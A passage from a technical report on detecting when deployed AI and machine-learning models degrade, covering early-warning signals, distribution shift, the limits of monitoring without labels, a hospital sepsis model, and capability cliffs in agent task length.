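This doesn't mean that seizures come without warning. Wilkat and colleagues note that decades of research have found other predictors of them.

The newest field test concerns honeybees. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, analyzed temperatures from ten hives, five of which collapsed after mites infested them. They scored each signal by the chance that it is stronger in a randomly chosen hive that collapsed than in one that survived, so that 0.5 is no better than a coin toss:

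| Signal in the hive temperature | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but nothing here suggests a usable alarm. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that later failed, but they also rose in healthy ones. A fall in average temperature was a slightly better predictor than either, so it makes sense to track an AI system's average quality before building a sophisticated stability monitor for it.

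Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a colony that does slow down before it collapses. With a year of data, they found no lasting, statistically significant signal, however often they sampled. With an unrealistically long record of 10,000 days, the signal became significant after about 1,600 days, much too late to help a beekeeper. In the previous section's terms, the precursor exists, but inspections would not reveal it in time.

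Researchers have tried to improve on the classical warning signals by training neural networks, usually on simulated examples, to recognize an approaching tipping point. The detector in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) gave earlier and more accurate warnings than the classical signals on most of 14 test systems. Such detectors are less reliable on unfamiliar cases. In *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on three simulated systems. A detector could be nearly perfect on the system it had trained on but sometimes did no better than guessing on another. A review, *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), likewise finds that learned detectors can give longer notice than critical slowing down but still raise false alarms, especially outside their training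 set.

In *Learning from the past*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a separate detector for each system instead of a universal one, using artificial data modeled on that system's past transitions. Across 12 real transitions in ancient seas, the climate and Pueblo societies, variance rose before nine and autocorrelation before seven, while chance alone would give about six for each. In most tests, which also included heart cells, the tailored detectors distinguished the approach to a transition from quieter periods better than either of these classical signals. But this method requires records of earlier failures of the same kind, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

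### Does an AI system have anything that can slow down?

Critical slowing down requires a state that carries over from one moment to the next. A deployed language model with fixed weights (the numbers set in training) has no such state. It answers every request from the same weights, and a bad answer to one user changes nothing in the model that could affect the next. In the simple model, this means that a is zero. If the quality of the language model's answers drifts, the cause is in its surroundings, such as the questions, the files or the harness. For example, the document assistant had not been recovering more and more slowly from small errors before the technician pointed it at the wrong folder.

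The software around the model may well have such a state. As the load approaches the servers' capacity, a queue of requests takes longer to clear after a burst of traffic, so this slowing down could warn of an overload, though it would not warn of wrong answers.

An agent that keeps notes is a better candidate. Suppose each wrong note leads the agent to write more wrong notes, while its checks remove some. Let a be the average number of wrong notes tomorrow for each one today. If a is 0.5, errors die out within days. If it is 0.99, about half remain after two months, and above 1 they multiply. If a rose gradually toward 1 as the notes became harder to check, the number of wrong notes would fluctuate more widely and more slowly before the errors began to multiply. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) uses equations for coordination that relies on memory and feedback, and similarly predicts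 that the variance and autocorrelation of the disagreement rise before coordination breaks down. It is an open question whether agents built on language models behave like these equations.

A system retrained on its own output also has a state, because each generation inherits the tendencies of the last. *Entropy Collapse* (Truong and Truong, 2025) models how such a system loses variety. Each generation favors outputs that were already common, more strongly at a lower sampling temperature T, while a share β of outside data restores some variety. Each generation multiplies a small imbalance between outputs by (1 − β)/T, and variety collapses once this factor exceeds 1.

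Truong and Truong conclude that variance and autocorrelation can give no warning, because variety collapses in a jump. This doesn't follow, since the marble also leaves the flattened bowl in a jump, after slowing down. Their factor corresponds to *a* in the simple model and reaches 1 at their threshold. With 10% outside data, gradually lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.91 would raise the factor from 0.90 to 0.99, and by the formula above the variance would grow almost tenfold. A better reason to expect no warning is their calculation that common settings lie beyond the threshold from the start, in which case there is no slow approach to observe.

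### Tests on neural networks

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested directly whether rising variance and autocorrelation warn of failure in a language model or an agent. The closest evidence comes from training, when the weights change at every step and the model can drift toward a threshold.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes sudden drops in ability during training. In a model with 3.7 billion weights, the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 percentage points at one checkpoint, and the score on a mathematics test fell by about 15. Both had recovered by the next checkpoint. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text and which developers watch most closely, did not spike at the time. This shows how easily a monitor can watch the wrong quantity, though it isn't a test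 of critical slowing down. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that the same problem can arise in theory. It analyzes a system with two variables in which the autocorrelation of one approaches 1 at the tipping point, while the other shows no slowing.

A more hopeful result concerns grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training examples abruptly begins to solve new ones. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) used an entropy measure to forecast this change an average of about 12,000 training steps ahead. However, the forecasting formula came from runs in which the network did grok, the kind of selection that Boettiger and Hastings warn about. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often entropy falls without grokking following.

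A proper test would be easier to run on agents than on lakes or hives. A developer could start 200 identical copies of an agent, gradually worsen conditions for half of them, and leave conditions unchanged for the rest. The developer could occasionally plant a small error in each agent's notes and time how long the agent takes to correct it. This would measure recovery directly, as the pulses did in the laser. The copies kept in unchanged conditions would provide the false alarm rate, which can't be calculated from incident reports.

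## Distribution shift and the limits of watching inputs

If a model with fixed weights becomes less accurate while the software and chips that run it are working properly, the data must have changed. Either the model is getting different inputs, or the same inputs now have different correct answers. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. Since correct answers are hard to obtain, operators often watch the inputs and outputs, which are easy to record. How much they can learn this way depends on the kind of shift.

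### Three kinds of shift

P(x) is how often each input x occurs, P(y) is how often each correct answer y occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely y is to be the correct answer for a given input x.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input) | P(x), the mix of inputs | The correct answer for a given input | A lender advertises to students and gets younger applicants. An applicant of a given age, income and debt is as likely to repay as before. |
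| Label shift | P(y), the mix of correct answers | The inputs that go with each answer | Flu season begins and more of a clinic's patients have flu. Flu causes the same symptoms as ever. |
| Concept drift | P(y\|x), the correct answer for a given input | Sometimes everything else | A company cuts its deadline for travel claims from 60 days to 30. Employees go on asking the same question. |

In the document assistant example at the start of this report, a model that had memorized "60 days" as the travel deadline would have started giving wrong answers in March, on the day the rule changed, even though the questions would have looked the same as February's.

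### Detecting shift without correct answers

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same source. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, can compare last year's purchases with this week's by finding, for every amount, the share of each set that falls below it. If 50% of the old purchases were under $20 but only 42% of the new ones are, the gap at $20 is 8 percentage points. The test uses the largest such gap, and a large gap between large samples is unlikely to be due to chance.

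An image or a text consists of thousands of numbers, so the analyst has to condense it before testing. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of doing this on small images altered with noise, rotation and other changes. Testing the probabilities that an existing image classifier assigned to its possible answers worked best overall. This method detected large shifts in 54% of trials with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect small shifts at the same rate. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect, with rates of 25% for 100 images and 66% for 10,000.

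Another method is to train a second classifier on half of the data to tell old inputs from new ones, then test it on the other half. If it does better than guessing, the data has changed. This method needed more data in the same experiments. With 100 images, it detected 21% of shifts, while the test on output probabilities detected 47%. But it also identifies the inputs that differ most from the old ones, so a person can check the model's answers on those.

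Neither method estimates accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to estimate it from the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. If a model gets 90% of 1,000 test examples right, the operator finds the level that its confidence exceeds on 90% of the 1,000, say 0.7. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on only 82% of next month's inputs, the estimated accuracy for that month is 82%. On a range of image and text data, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

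An operator can also reweight old test results. If the share of young applicants has doubled, each young applicant in the old data counts twice.

The shift tests assume that a harmful change will show up in the inputs, or in the summary of them that the analyst tests. The confidence method assumes that a confidence of 0.7 still corresponds to the same accuracy as before. Reweighting assumes that P(y|x) has not changed, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as the common assumption in this field.

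### Why identical inputs defeat every such check

No cleverer method can remove the need for assumptions. The argument has three premises:

1. The monitor receives only the model's inputs and outputs, and anything that can be computed from them, such as confidence.
2. The model produces its outputs from its inputs alone, apart from random choices that have nothing to do with the correct answer. If the mix of inputs is the same, so is the mix of outputs.
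3. The correct answers can change while the mix of inputs stays the same.

The monitor therefore gets the same readings whether the model is still right or has started to fail, so it raises an alarm equally often in both cases.

Suppose a bank's model approves purchases that look ordinary and blocks those that look suspicious. Fraudsters then learn to imitate the amounts, shops, times and devices of ordinary purchases exactly, and eventually they make 10% of the purchases that look ordinary.

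| Out of 10,000 purchases a day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Look ordinary, so the model approves them | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Look suspicious, so the model blocks them | 100 | 100 |
| Frauds approved | 10 | 990 |
| Frauds blocked | 80 | 80 |
| Genuine purchases blocked | 20 | 20 |
| Share of frauds caught | 89% | 7% |
| Accuracy | 99.7% | 89.9% |

A monitor can read only the first two rows, which have not changed. The confidence method would still estimate 99.7%. A classifier trained to tell last month's purchases from this month's would do no better than guessing. A shift test that gave a false alarm on 5% of healthy days would also go off on 5% of the days after the change.

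If only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, better monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs won't reveal it. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that, for models that rank stocks, no detector based on the model's scores can beat chance in this case, and that a signal guaranteed to work must use actual outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) likewise concludes that detecting such a change requires new data with correct answers.

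Two experiments confirm that monitoring inputs can miss a change in the correct answers. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, built a shift detector for models that make predictions from tables of data, then scrambled the correct answers and left the inputs alone. The models' accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of ten datasets the detector's score stayed within 0.03 of its score with no shift, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. On the tenth, the sampling procedure had slightly disturbed the inputs, and the detector detected that. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran a similar test on 1.37 million loans, and none of his four monitors changed at all. Both experiments held the inputs fixed on purpose, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

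### Do real changes leave a trace in the inputs?

The third premise rarely holds exactly. Fraudsters do not mimic perfectly, and whatever changes the correct answers usually changes some of the inputs too. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), detectors that work without correct answers depend on this happening often.

Even a small imperfection in the imitations can produce a detectable change. Suppose half of ordinary purchases take place in the evening, but 60% of the imitations do. The evening share of all purchases then rises from 50% to 51%. In a sample of 10,000, that share typically varies by half a point by chance, so a week of data would show the rise clearly. But a holiday or a rainy weekend could also move it by a point. The bank would know that something had changed but would have no reason to suspect fraud.

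Nguyen's group also tested their detector on 14 datasets with more realistic shifts. Seven of the shifts lowered the models' accuracy by more than about five points, and the detector caught at least 99% of the shifted batches in six of those seven, but that figure uses the better of two models for each dataset. With one of the models, the detector caught only 19% of the batches of tissue images from a new hospital. All 14 datasets had shifted inputs, so the tests show that harmful input shifts are often detectable, but we still don't know what share of harmful changes shift the inputs.

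A second reply is that an operator can compute accuracy under the right assumption. That is true, but the operator can't determine from the data which assumption is right. Imagine a model that diagnoses flu in every patient who coughs. When its developers tested it, half of the patients had flu. Of the patients with flu, 90% coughed, as did 30% of the others, so 60% of all patients coughed and the model was right 80% of the time. Now suppose that the share of patients who cough rises to 78%.

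If this is label shift, 80% of patients must now have flu, and the model's accuracy has risen to 86%. If it is covariate shift, a coughing patient is as likely to have flu as before, and accuracy has fallen to just under 78%. Recording more coughs would not show which assumption is correct. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, unless something is known about the particular model, its accuracy on new data can be worked out only if the assumptions about the shift allow a single possible P(y|x), so no method can work for every kind of shift.

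An operator may have good reason to make an assumption. For example, a clinic in January can reasonably assume that flu has become more common. But that assumption comes from outside the monitor, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on it.

### When inputs shift and accuracy does not

Monitoring inputs also commonly flags shifts that do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues split photographs of objects on a turntable, using views from one side as the old data and views from the other as the new. Their tests correctly detected a shift, but it did not harm the classifier. They also found a highly significant shift between the training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Researchers had treated that split as random, but the sixes leaned at a slightly different angle in each set.

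In one of the datasets Nguyen's group used, the model was 9.4 points more accurate on the shifted data than on the original. Twelve of the 15 existing detection methods they tried for comparison still raised an alarm almost every time.

Large samples make this worse, because with enough data a test can detect differences far too small to matter. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was highly significant but had no practical meaning. In his own 11 years of loan data, ordinary changes in the applications eventually pushed his combined severity score to its maximum, after which it could not have registered a real problem.

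Nguyen's group reduced false alarms by having the detector go off only if the model's average confidence had also fallen. For one of the two models, the share of harmless shifts it correctly ignored rose from 50% to 83%, while the share of harmful ones it caught fell only from 80% to 77%. But the detector now depends on the model's confidence, so an overconfident model would suppress true alarms.

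Other recent methods also try to detect harm, which is a better target than a change in the inputs. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tests for a rise in estimated errors as data arrives, with a controlled false alarm rate, and *Suitability Filter* (2025) tests whether accuracy has fallen below its level on a labeled test set. But all the correct answers these methods learn from are old, so they would also miss the bank's fraudsters.

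### When the correct answers come late

Most operators eventually find out whether the model was right, for example when a cardholder disputes a purchase or a borrower stops paying. Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit.

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month, and on January 1 its model starts approving twice as many bad ones, 8% instead of 4%. If it takes a year to learn whether a loan is good, the lender sees the first evidence the following January. In maintenance terms, the lead time is negative, because the first usable signal comes after the failure. By then the lender has made 12,000 loans, 480 more of them bad than it expected. Its figures will also keep looking bad for a year after it repairs the model, because they will still include loans made before the repair.

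Early outcomes can shorten the delay. A borrower who misses the first payment is probably a bad risk, and the lender knows this within weeks. But this also assumes that the people who will eventually default are still the ones who miss early payments.

The bank is in a better position because the correct answers already exist and it can pay to collect them. It could phone 50 customers a day whose purchases the model had approved and ask whether they made them. Before the change, about 1 approved purchase in 1,000 was a fraud, so an alarm set to go off at two or more frauds among the 50 would go off by mistake about once in 800 days. After the change, it would go off on 97% of days. The 50 answers would reveal a failure that 10,000 unlabeled purchases could not, though only after it had begun. The lender can't use this check, because a phone call today can't establish whether a borrower will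 repay next year.

### Do 91% of models degrade?

Articles about monitoring often repeat the claim that 91% of machine learning models get worse over time. The figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which tested four standard kinds of model on each of 32 datasets, for 128 combinations. Two of the datasets were on the weather in Basel, four on hospital waiting times, 15 on flight delays at US airports and 11 on stock prices. All the models predicted a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and none was a language model.

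For each combination, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, they picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested it on data from some days or months later. They then divided the model's mean squared error at that later time by its error when new. A ratio of 1 means the error has not changed.

The paper reports "temporal model degradation in 91% of cases", or about 116 of the 128 combinations, but doesn't state how far the ratio had to rise to count as degradation. A separate analysis treats a model as accurate until its error has doubled, but the paper doesn't state that the 91% figure uses that limit. The figure therefore means that most of these combinations got worse by an unspecified amount. It isn't a survey of models that companies use, and it doesn't show how many became unfit for their purpose.

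Vela and colleagues found abrupt decline after long stability. In one case a neural network performed well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model stayed accurate on the same data. They don't report how many combinations of model and dataset behaved this way. In other cases the typical error hardly moved while the spread of errors widened, and an operator who watched only the typical error would have been falsely reassured. Some errors rose and fell with the seasons, so a model can appear to degrade in the autumn and recover by itself in the spring.

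The paper's explanation is less convincing than its measurements. Vela and colleagues argue that "AI aging" is distinct from drift in the data, since they chose datasets without abrupt changes and found that different models aged differently on the same data. But these models did not change after training, so their average error could rise only if the inputs or the correct answers had changed. The researchers excluded sudden jumps in the quantity being predicted, but not concept drift, which is a change in how that quantity relates to the inputs. The comparison between models does show that one model can be far more sensitive than another to the same shift, so measuring the shift alone won't predict how much a given model will degrade.

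An abrupt decline is also easy to miss if a monitor averages over too long a period. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks a model's average error since deployment. If a model's error rate is 4% for 300 days and 14% for the next 30, that average rises only to 4.9%, while an average over the last 30 days would rise to 14%.

### A sepsis predictor in hospitals

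Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared sepsis alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 patient. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off within a month of its first COVID-19 patient.

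This shift was easy to see, but the alert counts could not show whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had canceled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more alerts may have been justified. But signs that used to indicate bacterial sepsis may now often have indicated COVID. The study did not measure accuracy. The hospital had to decide without knowing whether accuracy had fallen, and it based its decision on the staff's inability to cope with the alerts.

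The model had a more basic problem that no shift detector would have found. *From Algorithm to Bedside* summarizes an outside evaluation at a large academic hospital, where the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. A drift monitor compares this month's data with an earlier month's, so it cannot detect that a model has performed equally poorly since the day the hospital installed it.

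Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that it beat the original at all four health systems they studied. However, the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a threshold that works in one place may fail in another. More than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025.

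Hospitals can usually tell within days whether a patient had sepsis, so they have the correct answers that a lender lacks. But Wong, Currey and their co-authors note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without checking them on their own patients. The failure could therefore have been measured, but nobody measured it.

Slower shifts do less damage at any one time and are harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008 to 2010. A nurse would have had little chance of noticing the extra missed case.

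### Estimating a language model's accuracy without labels

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token before it picks one. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. It is low when one token is far more likely than the rest and high when many are about equally likely. If wrong answers tend to have higher entropy, an operator could estimate accuracy from probabilities the model already computes.

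In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tested this on nine open models with 3 to 20 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They summarized the entropy of each answer in a few statistics, trained a simple classifier to predict from these whether the answer was right, and averaged its predictions over sets of questions. After training on one easy and one very hard set of mathematics problems, the classifier estimated accuracy on eight other sets of mathematics and science problems with an average error of 3 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. It was much better at judging sets of questions than single answers, because its errors on single answers tend to cancel out in the average.

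That is good enough to discover that a model is far worse at one subject than another, but it might not catch the document assistant slipping from 96% to 91%. A constant error would cancel out in a comparison of one month with the next, but the study compared subjects, so it doesn't show whether the error stays constant over time. The predictions in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) likewise ranked datasets reasonably well when accuracy varied widely between them, but less reliably when the accuracies were close together.

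The results were also weaker for open-ended conversation, where Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used another language model's grades as the standard. The entropy estimates followed these grades closely for four of the nine models but had no statistically significant relation to them for the other five. The method could work for a model on mathematics and still fail on conversation, so an operator would have to grade many answers to find out whether it works for a particular model. The researchers also advise retraining the classifier whenever the settings for running the model change.

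*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) compares two ways to predict whether a model will succeed on a question. Some classifiers use only the question, while a simpler method uses the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The classifiers learn which kinds of question are easy, and what they learn doesn't carry over to new kinds. Average log-probability was at least as good on familiar questions and substantially better after a shift.

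Both signals measure the model's confidence given its input. The old file that the document assistant received gave the deadline as 60 days, and nothing in it suggested another figure, so the model would have been as confident in "60" as it would have been in "30" with the current file.

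## Capability cliffs: sharp drops and how sharp they really are

An AI system can begin to fail because someone gives it a longer or harder task than before, even if neither the system nor the correct answers have changed. If success falls sharply when a task becomes only slightly longer or harder, the system has a capability cliff. People also use the term for a sudden change in what a model can do between stages of training, or between a small model and a larger one. Operators encounter cliffs in task length during ordinary use, while jumps in training mostly concern developers. Either can result from a gradual underlying change, and finer measurement may then show the drop or jump coming.

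### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent has to complete n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the agent succeeds with probability p^n. At p = 0.99, it completes 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find the longest task an agent can complete with success rate s:

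H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999.

The same arithmetic can hide a degradation. If an update lowers step accuracy from 99.9% to 99%, success on 100-step tasks drops from 90% to 37%. But a developer who checks the update with 100 single-step questions has more than a one in three chance of seeing no mistakes.

Compounding errors alone make success rates fall gradually. The rate drops from 90% to 10% only when a task has about 22 times as many steps. The decline looks like a cliff when each increase in difficulty multiplies the number of steps, as in some of the puzzles discussed below.

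### A half-life for agents

METR, an organization that tests AI models, describes an agent by its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human needs for it, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's results on 170 tasks roughly fit a very simple rule, in which an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human work. This is a constant hazard rate. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

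2^(−t/h)

The agent then reaches 80% success only on tasks up to 0.32 times its horizon, and 99% only on tasks up to 0.0145 times its horizon. If the horizon were ten hours, the agent would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a human less than nine minutes.

If the hazard is constant, an agent that has worked for five hours without failing is exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in the first, so the time it has survived gives no warning. Many of the aircraft parts in the airlines' studies were also no more likely to fail when they were old than when they were newer. As with those parts, something other than age may still give a warning, such as a wrong figure in the agent's notes.

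The rule never fitted perfectly. It implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. In February 2026, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his hypothesis was probably wrong. A new analysis of METR's data had added a parameter k, making the probability of success 2^(−(t/h)^k), where t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. At k = 1 the hazard is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

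For the agent with a ten-hour horizon, k = 0.6 would shrink the 99% horizon from almost nine minutes to about half a minute. The curve METR uses fits the data slightly better, and according to Ord it puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher. These curves therefore don't give a dependable limit to anyone who needs 99% reliability.

### Does the risk change during a task?

A falling hazard would be reassuring, because an agent that got through the first few hours would be less likely to fail from then on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of success against task length can't establish that the hazard falls. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks, and on the other half has a 50% chance of failing in each hour. It completes 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and 56% of three-hour tasks. The hourly failure rate seems to fall from 25% to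 17% to 10%, but the hazard is constant within every task. The rate falls because, as tasks get longer, more of the agent's successes come from the half it never fails. Zhao also proves that such curves can't rule out a rising hazard.

Running the same task several times shows how much tasks differ from one another. Zhao reanalyzed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, and for several of the strongest models he found signs that it rises. But this interpretation assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

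Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic and found that it did not hold. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains in two versions, one that ended after 24 steps and one that continued to 48, with eight runs of each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but 573 of 800 runs of the long one, although those steps were identical in both. When the test was repeated with other settings, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% if the task ended there and 13.4% if it continued. Most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger effect when its task grew from 48 steps to 96.

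An operator who measures p on short tasks and calculates p^n will therefore be too optimistic. The experiment used small models and artificial problems, so the size of the error for a current agent is unknown.

Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy can also fall during a task because of mistakes in earlier turns. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than 50% of its runs were still error-free. A constant accuracy of 99% per step would have kept 86% of runs error-free. When the researchers planted more mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models were less accurate at turn 100.

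After one detected mistake, a model like this is likely to make more. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer did not have this weakness. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

### The puzzle collapse of 2025

The best-known evidence for a cliff comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that can grow one piece at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The researchers took 25 samples per model at each size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks (31 moves), but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and was near zero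 with a few more. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt did not help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiment had confused several kinds of failure. At about 10 tokens per move, a full answer for more than 12 or 13 disks would exceed the 64,000-token limit, and some models wrote that they were cutting the list short. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. The study counted models as failing with six or more pairs and a boat for three, even though those cases have no solution. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves, models did very well with 15 disks, though he ran only a few trials.

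The impossible puzzles were a mistake, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them, along with all towers of more than 12 disks. But a limit at 12 disks can't explain a collapse at eight. The first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models ran out of room. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, and it still had trouble at about eight disks. The same model solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so a puzzle's size can be a poor guide to its difficulty.

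A fixed error rate compounding over more moves doesn't explain the collapse either. A model that made a mistake about once in 40 moves would get through the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it. Its error rate per move must have been higher in the larger puzzle.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. They suppose that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to its input build up with the length of the task, and that the output stays correct until their combined size crosses a threshold. In one simple case of their formula, the chance of success on a task of n steps is 1 − 2^(−(h/n)²), where h is again the length at which the model succeeds half the time. With h = 100, the two accounts compare as follows:

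| Steps in the task | Success if every step carries the same risk | Success if errors build up to a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 99.998% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

Each row doubles the number of steps, as adding a disk does in the Tower of Hanoi. If the risk is the same at every step, failures on 25-step tasks already show that 100-step tasks will fail more often. If the risk instead jumps past a threshold between those lengths, a tester could run a thousand 25-step tasks and would probably see no failure.

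Raju and Netrapalli compared their formula with the results of about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks and three models from 2025. It fitted most of them well, deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. A formula that assumes independent errors at a fixed rate fitted poorly. They tested repetitive tasks such as arithmetic, so a programming agent's failures may follow a different curve.

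The Apple study also found a possible warning sign. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, then less as they neared the size at which they collapsed. A harness can count reasoning tokens without access to the right answer. But the drop came at about the same size as the collapse, which leaves little or no lead time, and it was much clearer in OpenAI's o3-mini than in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of a model solve the Tower of Hanoi together, token use stayed high while the pair moved disks back and forth without making progress.

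### Where the cliffs are in 2026

The Tower of Hanoi is no longer a practical obstacle. A model that can run code can solve it with a short program. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that made more than a million moves without such a program and made no mistakes. The system gave each move to a separate agent and settled disagreements by voting.

Newer models still have cliffs when they work without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on reconstructing a long logical formula. Each model received all the earlier terms and 32 examples, and had to find the next term. A guess would be right once in 220 tries.

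| Earlier terms supplied | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

The models' own earlier mistakes can't have caused this collapse, because the researchers supplied the correct earlier terms every time. The amount of calculation inside a single step did grow. The test also doesn't show how sharp the drop is, because the researchers tried nothing between 15 and 127 terms on these two models.

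In another experiment, Koplow and colleagues let two smaller models solve one step with code, then switched code execution off. The working program and its output were still in the models' input, but both models got the next step right less than 1% of the time. An agent's place on the curve therefore depends on its tools, and losing one can make an easy task nearly impossible.

Long projects remain difficult even for strong agents. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated scientific investigations, reports that a strong model solved 8 of 14 eight-stage investigations, while a reference solver solved 13. On three longer kinds of investigation, with 13 to 20 stages, GPT-6.1 Sol solved at most 2 of 8 of each kind. These samples are too small to distinguish a cliff from a steep but gradual decline.

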